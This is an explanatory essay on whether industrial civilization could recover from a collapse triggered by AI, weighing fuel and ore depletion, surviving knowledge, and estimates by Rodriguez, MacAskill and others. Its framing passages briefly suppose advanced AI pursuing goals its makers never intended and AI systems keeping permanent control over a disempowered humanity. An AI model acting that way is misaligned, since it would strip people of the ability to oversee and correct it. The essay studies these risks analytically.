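# Would industrial civilization recover after an AI-triggered collapse?

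## What collapse and recovery mean

A civilizational collapse is a large, lasting, worldwide loss of industry, trade, government and specialised knowledge that leaves some people alive. Recovery means regaining, by any route, roughly the technological level the world had before the collapse. Writing on collapse and recovery has mostly considered nuclear war and pandemics, but artificial intelligence is now also a possible cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several ways advanced AI could contribute to a civilization-scale disaster. A system may pursue goals its makers never intended, or people may use a working system to do harm. Careless organisations and hurried competitors can increase either danger. A sub-extinction AI catastrophe is a disaster of this kind that kills many people or wrecks industry but leaves survivors.

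Those survivors would start again on a planet where industry has already extracted the richest ores and the coal, oil and gas that were easiest to reach. Industry has also left behind things that no earlier people had, including machines to take apart, refined metal in every city, and books in some 2.6 million libraries. A large part of the dispute about recovery is whether these would make up for the missing ore and fuel.

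### What a collapse takes away

Writers define collapse differently. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, as Roman explains in *Theories and Models*, defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A single society can collapse in this sense, as the western Roman Empire did. The *Civilizational collapse* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defines it as a drastic fall in population or complexity across essentially the whole world for an extended period. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, says a society has collapsed when it can no longer make most industrial and post-industrial technology.

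How close the Black Death came to a collapse depends on the definition. In the fourteenth century it killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people, and Europe's population took two centuries to recover. A definition based on population might treat this as close to a collapse, but it was nowhere near one by the technological definition, because Europe's technology and economy kept developing.

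No event on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so history has no example of a worldwide collapse. The cases that scholars study, such as the fall of Rome or the end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean, were regional. Rome's population did not pass its ancient peak again until the 1930s, but all that time other places kept their cities, crops and crafts. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no such neighbours to learn from, so the old cases are weak evidence for or against recovery.

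Sienicki and Sienicki offer no numerical threshold for collapse. They argue that anyone measuring a collapse has to name the functions that matter, measure how much of each has been lost, and say what would count as restoring it. For the question of recovery, the functions to assess separately are industry, farming and science.

If only industry collapses, factories and power grids stop, but people still grow crops and keep animals, and they live somewhat as Europeans did before 1750. Losing farming too would be a much deeper collapse. Luisa Rodriguez's pessimistic case is a world without industry or domesticated crops, in which people hunt and gather. She described it in a draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and later posted with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. A loss of science is harder to see from outside. Villagers might still boil their water because their grandparents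 did, but not know about germs, and so see no reason to wash their hands before delivering a baby.

Jehn (2024) divides the development of human societies into three stages: from foraging to early farming or herding, from there to a settled pre-industrial society, and from that to industry. How long recovery takes then depends on where the survivors start, how much they have lost and how far they want to develop. People who had lost only industry would have to repeat the last stage, while people who had also lost farming would have to repeat all three.

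The historical evidence is also much better for some stages than for others. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people will take it up again wherever the climate allows. The industrial revolution happened once, in Britain, and spread from there. Rodriguez points out that a single case cannot show whether the event was likely or a fluke. Science is not one of Jehn's stages, but whether it survived would affect how fast people could move through all of them.

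### What counts as recovering

If some survivors have kept their farms and want machines again, whether they have enough fuel depends on what they are trying to regain.

Coal looks plentiful if the goal is the steam power of the 1850s. Rodriguez gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle, an American surface mine that produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That is double what all of Great Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution.

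The same pit looks small if the goal is present-day living standards. Rodriguez estimates that an average American's way of life takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, and an average European's 40,000. A ton of coal from that mine holds roughly 5,000 kilowatt-hours of heat, so its entire output for 2018 would have met the needs of about 5.5 million Americans or 12.5 million Europeans. Mining that much also took giant diggers and trucks that the survivors would not have at first. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty a little, because a frugal society could have antibiotics, radio and computers on much less energy than an American uses now.

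A third possible goal is lasting safety, which coal cannot provide, however much of it remains. A world that had rebuilt today's laboratories, weapons and AI systems could wreck itself again, a danger that MacAskill has named Sisyphus risk. The rebuilt world might not be a decent place either. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, made this point in a comment on A Happier World's script. Belfield thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, though possible, and that it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

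Recovery, as defined at the start, falls between these goals. It requires much more than steam engines but does not guarantee safety or good government. Survivors would not have to copy the past, so a society that reached electric power through water turbines, without an age of coal, would have recovered just as fully. Sienicki and Sienicki use a still looser definition, under which people need only keep or regain the capacities that a viable human future requires, whether or not today's institutions and technologies ever return.

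### When a collapse is an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints that fit this description:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse: people may live on, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization.
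- Permanent human disempowerment: humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going, along with every realistic means of getting it back. People in this condition could be numerous, healthy and rich.

The endpoints can overlap, and none leads automatically to another. Even if a disaster destroyed every government on Earth, it would take some further mechanism to kill the last scattered communities. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, similarly distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord's dystopia is a civilization stuck in a terrible form with little or no value, whereas the disempowered humanity that Sienicki and Sienicki describe might be quite comfortable. They concede that calling such a condition existential involves a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

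Hilary Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a collapse can be an existential catastrophe even if people survive it. In her example, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. In every later century, fewer people live than would otherwise have lived, and they live worse. Over the whole future, the loss could be nearly as great as from extinction, so a definition that mentions only extinction is too narrow.

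Greaves goes on to examine definitions that rest on expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On this approach an event is an existential catastrophe if

loss of expected value from the event > α × loss of expected value from immediate, painless extinction

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and calls 50% reasonable too. The chance of recovery then becomes part of the definition. Assume, for simplicity, that a collapse without recovery forfeits nearly all the value of the future and that a collapse with recovery forfeits almost none. The left side is then the chance of non-recovery multiplied by the loss from extinction. With α at 50%, a collapse counts as existential as soon as recovery is less likely than not.

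Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard, under which calling a collapse permanent requires explaining what would keep preventing recovery. In their view, a low estimated chance of recovery reflects what observers do not know and does not make a collapse irreversible. Failure to recover by a chosen date does not show that it is irreversible either. This usage is better for judging evidence because it separates what happens from what people expect to happen. Under it, a collapse that people reverse after three thousand years is horrific but not an existential catastrophe.

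Their bookkeeping also shows where recovery enters an estimate of the risk from AI:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

Here C is a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI causes or helps to cause, and Q is the probability that humanity, given C, avoids all three endpoints. The last term covers slow routes to an endpoint that involve no sudden disaster, such as a gradual surrender of decisions to machines. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it. Avoiding all three endpoints requires more than rebuilding. If survivors restored every factory but AI systems kept permanent control, humanity would have recovered its technology and still have reached one of the endpoints.

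All of this assumes that losing the long future would be an enormous loss, which Greaves notes is contested. The assumption follows naturally from the view that a world's goodness is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It follows much less clearly if what matters most is how events affect particular people, or if relieving suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

### Fuel, metal and skill

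Depletion matters because it might provide the explanation that Sienicki and Sienicki demand. Burned coal will not be replaced on any timescale that matters to people. Judging whether this prevents recovery requires some terms from energy analysis and mining, and a term for knowledge that is hard to convey in books.

Energy return on investment, or EROI, compares the energy that a source delivers with the energy that people spend to obtain it:

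EROI = energy delivered ÷ energy spent to obtain it

A mine that delivers 20 units of energy as coal for every unit used in digging and hauling has an energy return on investment (EROI) of 20. The share left for everything else is 1 − 1/EROI, or 95% here. As EROI falls, this share shrinks slowly at first and then very fast. A fall in EROI from 20 to 10 lowers it from 95% to 90%, which a society would hardly notice, while a fall from 3 to 1.5 lowers it from two-thirds to one-third. At an EROI of 1, the mine yields no surplus. An abundant fuel can therefore be useless for powering an industrial society if digging and hauling it takes too much energy.

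Ore grade is the share of mined rock that is the wanted metal. Producing one tonne of copper takes at least 200 tonnes of rock at a grade of 0.5%, compared with at least 20 tonnes at 5%. Poorer ore therefore requires more digging, crushing and hauling per tonne of metal. Most of that work takes energy, so the problem of getting metal is partly a problem of getting fuel.

The in-use stock is the metal in buildings, machines, vehicles and goods. It includes the copper wiring in an office block's walls but not copper still in the ground. After a collapse, much of this metal would have no living owner, and survivors could salvage it, already refined, from abandoned cities.

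Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing, such as a surgeon's feel for how tightly to pull a stitch. Rodriguez says much of the important skill in medicine and science is tacit. Such skill can be lost when the last person who has it dies, even if the books describing it survive.

There are three main positions. The first is that recovery is doubtful because the first industrial revolution used up the cheap fuel and rich ore that a second would need. The second, taken in Rodriguez's draft, is that recovery is very likely because survivors could use what was left behind, including books, and would have a very long time to try. The third is that recovery would not end the danger, because the rebuilt civilization would have to survive inventing its most dangerous technologies again.

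## The case that depletion leaves only one chance

### Early statements

Harrison Brown, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gave one of the earliest full statements of the depletion argument. In *The Challenge of Man's Future*, Brown (1954) asked whether industrial society could last once it had burned its fossil fuels. He thought a switch to nuclear, solar and water power was possible, but only once. If a catastrophe stopped machine civilization, he wrote, it would "probably never again come into existence".

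Brown compared the resources early industry used with those left in the 1950s. Early miners picked up copper crystals and lumps of coal from the ground, dug iron without much trouble and reached oil with shallow wells. By 1954 miners were following coal seams ever deeper, oil companies were drilling thousands of feet, often under the sea, and metal was coming from very lean ores. Only a highly mechanised society could work such deposits, and Brown thought no society could have reached that stage without the rich deposits then running out. He expected the problem to get worse as industry moved on to seawater, ordinary rock and sunlight, which need still more elaborate machines. An industrial world could therefore solve its own resource shortage and still make it harder for any survivors of a collapse to rebuild industry.

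After a collapse, Brown foresaw famine and disease, then a slow recovery to a farming world of about 5 billion people. They would live much as most Chinese people did in the 1950s, or Europeans in the early eighteenth century, with only wood and water power for energy and hardly any metal. Brown believed the shortage of metal would rule out widespread electricity, but he gave no weight to the refined metal left in ruined cities, which is a serious omission.

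The astronomer Fred Hoyle put the argument more strongly in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964). Replying to people who expected another species to take over if humans failed, he wrote that with coal, oil and rich ores gone, "no species however competent" could climb back to high technology. He said each planet had "one chance, and one chance only" (quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*).

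Unlike Brown, Hoyle left no room for doubt. He thought even survivors with a complete engineering library would fail to rebuild industry. His argument fits human survivors better than the successor species he had in mind, because a new intelligent species might take tens of millions of years to evolve, long enough for some new coal and ore to form. Hoyle's passage contains no estimate of how much was left in the ground. Franklin, a Caltech applied scientist who reviewed the book, called Hoyle subjective and speculative, though always honest.

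The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument into the study of threats to humanity's whole future in *Existential Risks* (2002). He used "crunch" for futures in which people survive but their development stops for good, and listed the loss of easily exploited coal, oil and minerals as the first cause. He added that a rebirth might be easier if plenty of information survived, a possibility missing from Hoyle's version. Bostrom judged crunches of all kinds much less likely than "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that kill everyone, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

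### Dartnell's essay

The fullest version of the fuel argument is more tentative than Brown's or Hoyle's. *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) asks whether an advanced civilization needs easy access to fossil fuels. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who had already written a popular guide to rebuilding the world from scratch, answered "maybe" but warned that doing without fossil fuels would be extremely difficult.

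Without fossil fuels, survivors would find it much harder to produce heat than motion. As Dartnell explains, they could attach generators to windmills and waterwheels, then use the electricity to run motors, trams and trains. Smelting metal, making glass, roasting the ingredients of cement and producing artificial fertiliser all take a great deal of heat. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but they struggle to match the temperature inside a blast furnace. The obvious alternative is to burn wood.

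Growing wood for fuel takes land. Foresters can get a steady supply by coppicing, which means cutting trees such as ash or willow that regrow from the stump and can be cut again in five to 15 years. Pre-industrial Britain did this well but still could not meet its needs, because its growing population wanted both more farmland and more fuel. From the mid-sixteenth century it turned increasingly to coal. By Dartnell's figures, a hectare of coppice yields as much energy in a year as five to 10 tonnes of coal. At that rate, replacing the roughly 50 million tons that Britain mined in 1850 would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or between a quarter and a half of the island.

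A collapse would ease this pressure for a while. Dartnell said in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that most of the farmland would stand empty and forest would cover it again within a decade or two. He expected the shortage to return as the population grew.

Cheap coal at the pit also let mine owners run the first practical steam engines, which wasted about 99% of the heat in their fuel. Dartnell doubts that a society without such coal could afford to run wasteful prototypes until someone improved them. It might then never learn to make the closely fitting parts of an internal combustion engine, since engineers developed much of that skill by building simpler steam engines.

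Dartnell thinks the best prospects would be in places such as Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast-flowing water and large forests. He writes that a slow industrialisation there, using renewable electricity and sustainably grown wood, might work, but he is not sure it would.

Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that in the essay he had imagined a world with no reachable coal, perhaps because the collapse came a century or two from now, or because the survivors lived too far from a surface mine. He said that plenty of coal is still close to the surface, though survivors would struggle to get much oil. His doubts therefore apply in full only to a world that has burned far more of its coal, or to survivors who cannot reach what is left.

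Dartnell's essay was one of only two detailed treatments of recovery that MacAskill knew of in August 2022, so a small literature relies heavily on it. Rodriguez drew on the same research in a draft that Dartnell supervised, but she was more hopeful. She judged that survivors could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than people did the first time.

### The argument step by step

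Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first industrial revolution depended on rich, shallow deposits that people could work with simple tools.
2. Industry has used up those deposits, and reaching what remains takes advanced machinery.
3. Only an industrial society can build, power and repair that machinery.
4. Survivors would have no adequate substitute for the lost deposits.
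5. Therefore a society that lost its industry could not start again.

The claim about substitutes is easy to leave out, and Brown and Hoyle barely defend it, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Survivors might find another way to power a second industrial revolution, and Dartnell's essay is mostly about whether they could.

The case is most persuasive for fuel and metal together, since each shortage makes the other worse. Extracting metal from poor ore takes a great deal of fuel, and reaching deep fuel takes metal for pumps, drills and cable. An industrial society can keep both supplies going because it already has both, but a village with neither has no obvious place to start.

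Ordinary goods depend on industry in the same way. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted ore and tried to make plastic from oil. The finished toaster worked for thirty seconds, even though he built it while living in a working industrial society.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Those who doubt that the first industrial revolution depended on shallow deposits can point out that Britain burned coal because it was available and cheap, which doesn't prove that Britain needed it. With only one case to go on, nobody can tell whether a country rich in waterfalls and timber would have industrialized on its own, but later.

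The claim that all remaining resources are out of reach is weakest for coal, because some seams are still near the surface. It is also weaker for metal, if cities count as deposits. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors could smelt the frame of a fallen skyscraper a thousand years later with 1600s methods, because even badly corroded metal is a rich ore. The claim is much stronger for oil than for coal or metal.

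Others dispute that advanced machinery needs a whole industrial society behind it. They point to the machines and books that survivors would inherit. Dartnell thinks engineers could also prepare plans now for a wind generator that people with medieval tools could build. Alexander Rose, director of the Long Now Foundation, which is assembling a library for rebuilding civilization, is more cautious about such inheritances. He observes that the engineering works of fallen empires stood in plain sight for centuries, and that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

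Wood, charcoal, falling water and scrap are the main proposed substitutes for accessible coal. The whole argument may depend on whether they could supply enough high-temperature heat.

A critic could also accept a softened form of every premise and still reject the conclusion. Hard-to-reach deposits and poor substitutes would make a restart slow and unlikely in any given century, but not impossible. Only Hoyle uses a word as strong as "cannot." Brown's "probably" is easier to defend, and so is the view that depletion reduces the chance of recovery gradually, with each collapse leaving the next survivors fewer resources.

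### A simulation of depletion and collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, included depletion in a simulation of civilizations that collapse and restart, to estimate how much of the time a technological civilization would be detectable from far away. They simulated ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, ranging from an authoritarian state short of resources to an egalitarian society with plenty. They ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most of the inputs.

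The simulation follows two quantities, technological capacity (T), which starts at 1, and a stock of resources (R), which starts at R₀. In every active year they change like this:

T next year = T + r

R next year = R − δ

Here r is the yearly growth of technology and δ is the depletion rate. Civilization collapses if the stock runs out, or if a random disaster strikes, which has a fixed probability (h) each year. At a collapse:

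T after = c × T before

R after = 0

The collapse factor c is the share of technology that survives. After the collapse, nothing changes for a set number of dormant years. The stock then returns to f × R₀, and growth resumes. Blanco and colleagues call f the recovery fraction and interpret it broadly, as surviving infrastructure, stored reserves or natural regrowth.

The scenario called Living with the Land contains no random disasters, so its course is easy to work out by hand. The society starts with 600 units, uses 2.5 a year and runs out after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years, gets back 10% of the original stock, or 60 units, and exhausts that in 24 years. The cycle of 100 dormant years and 24 active years then repeats. This gives 384 active years in 1,000, very close to the 38% in the full simulation.

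| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Recovery fraction | Dormant years | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 10% | 100 | 38% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 20% | 60 | 57% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 35% | 70 | 87% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 35% | 70 | 91% |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Golden Age and one other scenario stayed active for the full 1,000 years because Blanco and colleagues set depletion and disasters to zero. A third scenario avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. The other seven collapsed in every run.

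Blanco and colleagues then changed one input at a time in those seven scenarios. The depletion rate and the recovery fraction generally made the most difference, and near certain thresholds a small change in either had a large effect. The exception was Sword of Damocles, a high-technology scenario with frequent random disasters, where the disaster rate mattered most. They suggest that using fewer resources may do at least as much to avoid collapse as reducing existential hazards such as misaligned AI. The ranking of inputs depends partly on how much they varied each one, and they varied the depletion rate widely, from 0.1 to 2.5.

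Blanco and colleagues derived the stocks and depletion rates from the story behind each scenario, not from measurements, and they say that their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Living with the Land has the fastest depletion of the ten scenarios, although they describe it as a low-impact society. The simulation can therefore calculate the consequences of a given depletion rate, but it contains no information about how depleted the Earth is.

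Its rules also leave out the central step in Brown's argument, that people without machines could not get at the resources that remained. Every collapse ends in a restart after a set delay, with the same share of the original stock each time, so no civilization can fail for good. Technology has no influence on how much of the stock people can reach, and losing it never makes the next start harder. This is why the collapse factor had almost no effect on the results. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model does not link technology to accessible resources.

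The simulation also counts a civilization as active whenever its stock is above zero, which is a much lower bar than recovery. In Living with the Land, technology climbs from 1 to 2.44 before the first collapse, drops to 0.49, and rises only to 0.63 before the second. Later peaks settle at around 0.18, so the society keeps restarting but never comes close to its first peak.

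## The case that recovery is very likely

In the simulation by Blanco and colleagues, a collapsed society always restarts after a fixed delay. Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take. She accepts that resource depletion would slow survivors down, but she thinks they would have enough time to recover, because natural disasters are unlikely to wipe out a scattered human population within tens of thousands of years.

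She starts from a world of hunter-gatherers, works out how long farming and industry took to appear the first time, guesses how much faster they would return, and then calculates the chance that people would survive that long.

### Was the first industrial revolution a fluke?

Rodriguez treats farming as the easy step in recovery. Because it began independently several times, she expects it to return within years in a suitable climate, and she adds almost no time for it in her main estimate.

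Industrialization began only once, but this is weaker evidence that it was a fluke than it seems. By the eighteenth century, trade linked much of the world, so British machines and methods spread before other regions had time to invent their own. Separate industrial revolutions could have happened only in places cut off from each other, as the early farming regions were.

Historians have therefore looked for earlier societies that came close to industrializing. One candidate is Rome between the first century BCE and the first century CE, when its population grew fast, it burned more coal, its people bought more meat and other consumer goods, and its property law rewarded investment. A stronger candidate is China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), where workshops ran water-powered textile machinery and iron production rose sharply. Officials registered 6.2 million households in 980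 and 17.5 million in 1101. People eat about the same amount of salt whatever its price, so the fact that salt sales more than doubled between 995 and 1078 suggests that the population boom was real. The growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell.

Whether either society could have gone on to industrialise is disputed. Rodriguez describes three camps:

- Some scholars think a growing population with money to spend was enough. On this view Rome and Song China were simply unlucky, and survivors of a collapse would probably industrialise again without much delay.
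- Others think industry also needed abundant natural resources, which only extractive societies such as colonial empires could command. This view gives depletion the most weight.
- A third group thinks Britain also needed unusual institutions and an unusual culture. Its coal was cheap and its workers were expensive, so inventors had a reason to replace labour with machines, and the Enlightenment had given them the scientific method.

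Even the third group disagrees about which British circumstances mattered. One theory is that wages were high because the Black Death left fewer workers to share the same land. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that such gains faded within a century, and Frey points out that the plague struck all of Europe while only Britain industrialised. Frey argues that Britain industrialised because its government sided with factory owners against the workers whom machines displaced, whereas the French government sided with the workers.

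The Americas are another, less encouraging test. In his *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill observes that people there had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still not close to industrial technology. Europeans then colonised them, so nobody knows when, or whether, they would have industrialised. MacAskill still expects survivors to face fewer barriers, because they would probably have some record of how industry worked. That is reasonable, but it makes the case for recovery depend much more on surviving knowledge than on the history of earlier societies.

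### From one event to a waiting time

To be cautious, Rodriguez sided with the third group and assumed that Britain's circumstances were special. That still left open how rare they were. She modelled the return of industry with an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that has the same small chance of happening every year, however long people have already waited:

P(industry has returned by year t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

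Here m is the average wait, which is 10,000 years in her central case, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. The formula then gives industry about a 5% chance of returning within 500 years and a 95% chance within 30,000, which are the ends of her 90% range.

In her pessimistic case, Britain was so lucky that industry would appear as early as it did in only 10% of re-runs of history. The average wait then rises to about 90,000 years, with a 90% range of 4,400 to 280,000.

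Rodriguez's central case has a small inconsistency. She says she chose its settings so that industrialisation happens in half of all re-run histories. If half industrialise within 10,000 years, the average wait is about 14,400 years and the range runs from about 740 to 43,000. This makes little difference to her conclusion, as the survival figures below show.

More importantly, the 50% and 10% figures are assumptions about how lucky Britain was, and the formula only converts them into years. The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also questionable. Population, trade and technical skill built up over the millennia before 1750, so the yearly chance of an industrial revolution was probably much higher in 1700 than in 5000 BCE. If the chance depends on such a build-up, survivors' wait would be longer if the collapse destroyed more of it.

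### How much faster the second time

Survivors would not start from scratch. Rodriguez guessed how much each difference between their situation and that of earlier societies would speed up or slow down their recovery, using multipliers where 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Difference from the first time | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, offset by leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
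| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplying the low figures together gives 2.7 and multiplying the high ones gives 90, so she estimates that recovery would be roughly 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialisation.

The first row is her answer to the depletion argument. She thinks leftover goods would probably help recovery more than the missing ore and fuel would hinder it, although her range allows for the opposite. One of her examples is the precision screw, which toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to perfect. Survivors who found one long, accurately threaded screw in a ruined workshop could use it to cut many more. She adds that the balance could change after several collapses, because each one would leave less to work with.

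Surviving institutions affect the total far more than anything else on the list. Rodriguez argues that laws, religions and political customs often outlast tools. If survivors kept the habit of testing ideas by experiment, she thinks they could get through their own Middle Ages much faster than Europe did. She calls this view "very speculative". Without this factor, the combined multiplier falls to between 0.5 and 9, so recovery could take almost twice as long as the first industrialisation did. She later listed too much faith in the continuity of culture and institutions among the most likely reasons she might be wrong.

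Hostility to technology is the obstacle most relevant to an AI catastrophe, since survivors might blame machines for the disaster and refuse to rebuild them. Rodriguez doubts this would last, because every group of survivors would have to keep refusing indefinitely. Enforcing a worldwide ban would itself take advanced weapons and surveillance. She also notes that when governments agreed to ban lasers that blind people permanently, weapons makers developed lasers that dazzle them temporarily.

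A lasting ban on AI would not stop a society from recovering its power stations, medicine and chemistry. In a 2021 podcast for 80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez and the interviewer Rob Wiblin discussed the novel *Dune*, in which people ban computers after a war with thinking machines but, as Wiblin remarked, still have spaceships.

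Rodriguez also cites Japan, which shut out most foreign technology for generations. It reversed course in the nineteenth century, when foreign warships showed how weak it had become, and then modernised extremely quickly by sending people abroad to study machines and bring some home. This supports her view that competition wears down a refusal to modernise, but the pressure on Japan came from countries that had already industrialised. After a worldwide collapse, some group would first have to industrialise without that pressure.

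To get her final timescales, Rodriguez divided each average wait by the multipliers. In the central case, dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives a range of about 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic average of 90,000 years becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years. These ranges reflect only her uncertainty about the multipliers. Each figure is an average, so the actual wait could be much longer or shorter.

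The shortest figure is hard to take literally. It would give hunter-gatherers about a century to reach the equivalent of Britain in 1750, and Britain then took more than 250 years to reach today's technology. By 2021 Rodriguez was suggesting a couple of thousand years at the longest. Ladish (2020) expected full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years. One reader who commented on Rodriguez's draft thought history was a poor baseline, because people had to discover basic physics and germ theory the first time, whereas survivors would have books explaining them.

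### Would people survive the wait?

These disagreements about speed matter less than they seem to, because natural extinction is such a slow threat. Rodriguez took her estimate of that threat from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who reasoned from how long humans have already survived. From the long record of the whole genus *Homo*, they concluded that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. If it is exactly that high, the chance of surviving for T years is:

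P(survive T years) = (1 − 1/870,000)^T

People would have a 99.99% chance of surviving for 100 years, 99.9% for 1,000 years, 99.6% for 3,700 years and 96.3% for 33,000 years.

Since the wait is itself uncertain, it is slightly better to calculate the chance that recovery comes before extinction. If both can happen in any year at a constant rate, and T is now the average wait, that chance is:

P(recovery comes first) = 870,000 ÷ (870,000 + T)

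The two formulas agree to within a tenth of a percentage point for all four spans. Rodriguez reports a range of 97% to 99.99%, and her published figures match the second formula. Her lower figure is 97% instead of 96% because she rounded the smallest speed-up from 2.7 to 3, which shortens the longest wait to 30,000 years.

Using only the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the yearly chance of natural extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The second formula gives these results for all three rates:

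| Average wait | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (central case, fastest) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3,700 years (central case, slowest) | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| 1,000 years (pessimistic case, fastest) | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 33,000 years (pessimistic case, slowest) | 96% | 73% | 30% |

The 30% is a lower bound because it combines the longest average wait with a natural risk that is almost certainly too high. The *Homo* record is more relevant here because, for nearly all of the period it covers, people and their ancestors lived in small foraging groups, much as the survivors would in Rodriguez's scenario.

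Recovery also remains likely under more pessimistic assumptions. If surviving institutions gave no help, the longest average wait would grow from 33,000 years to about 165,000, but the chance of recovery would still be 84% at the lowest rate of natural extinction. Correcting the inconsistency in the central case reduces its lowest chance of recovery only from 99.6% to 99.4%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

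The calculation assumes that either people recover or a natural disaster kills them first, so anyone who survives long enough is certain to recover. It leaves out the possibility Brown and Hoyle had in mind, that people survive for as long as the planet allows but never industrialise again. It also leaves out new human-caused disasters before recovery.

If s is the chance that a collapse leaves people permanently stuck, the full estimate is:

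P(recovery) = (1 − s) × P(recovery comes before natural extinction)

If the chance of permanent stagnation is 10%, the chance of recovery is between 87% and 90% for every recovery time Rodriguez considers. If the chance of stagnation is 50%, the chance of recovery is between 48% and 50%. Her 97% estimate therefore applies only if permanent stagnation is impossible, and she has much less evidence about that than about natural extinction.

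Rodriguez does describe one way people might get stuck. People who know little about farming can feed only a small population, which has fewer people to think of improvements. If each harvest barely feeds everyone, nobody will risk a field on an untested method. She thinks traps like this probably slowed people down in the past, and she expects books and leftover tools to help survivors out of them. But she lists underestimating the trap among the ways she might be wrong, along with key resource shortages she does not know about.

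Rodriguez warned that the draft probably contained errors. She posted it more than two years after she stopped working on it, partly because other researchers had already built on it and she wanted people to be able to check it. In the 2021 podcast, she acknowledged that she leans towards optimism and tends to assume that people will do something if it is technically possible and clearly useful.

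By the time she posted the draft, she also thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote it, mainly because of extreme climate change. Fossil fuel emissions could make the world so hot that farming would be much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels. This undermines the first step of her argument, which relies on a climate that allows farming to return within years. If the heat stretched the average wait to 300,000 years, the chance of recovery would fall to 74%, even with the natural extinction rate still at 1 in 870,000 and nothing else going wrong.

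MacAskill agrees that the heat would last. His *What We Owe The Future* notes give a best guess that the world would still be about as warm 10,000 years after emissions stop as when they stopped. He is less worried about farming. The notes cite a finding by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that 5°C of local warming has almost no effect on crop yields in temperate regions. They also say that even with 15°C of warming, North America, Europe and China would stay below the temperatures that kill the major food crops. However, crops can survive without producing the large surpluses a society needs to support miners and engineers. Climate damage on this scale would probably make recovery much slower and limit it to fewer places, but the evidence in the notes does not suggest that it would end farming everywhere.

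### MacAskill's estimates

MacAskill thinks recovery is very likely but allows for permanent failure. In his 2022 book, he put the chance of recovery at 95% or more with the resources available now, and below 90% if people have used up the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. Losing those fuels would therefore at least double the chance of failure he allows for, though he does not expect it to prevent recovery. In late 2025, he considered a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million survivors, and put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%.

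These percentages are judgements, based partly on the fact that today's world has far more people than past societies needed to develop. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million. The *What We Owe The Future* notes equate that with the world's population in 2500 BCE, when people already had cities and writing. If 99.9% died, the remaining 8 million would, by the same rough method, match the population of about 8300 BCE, when farming was still new.

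The notes include a good objection to this comparison from a colleague, Matthew van der Merwe. A healthy six-year-old may weigh 20 kilograms, but an adult whose weight fell to 20 kilograms would almost certainly die. Similarly, a society that grew to 80 million people is not in the same condition as one that has just fallen to 80 million by losing 99% of its people.

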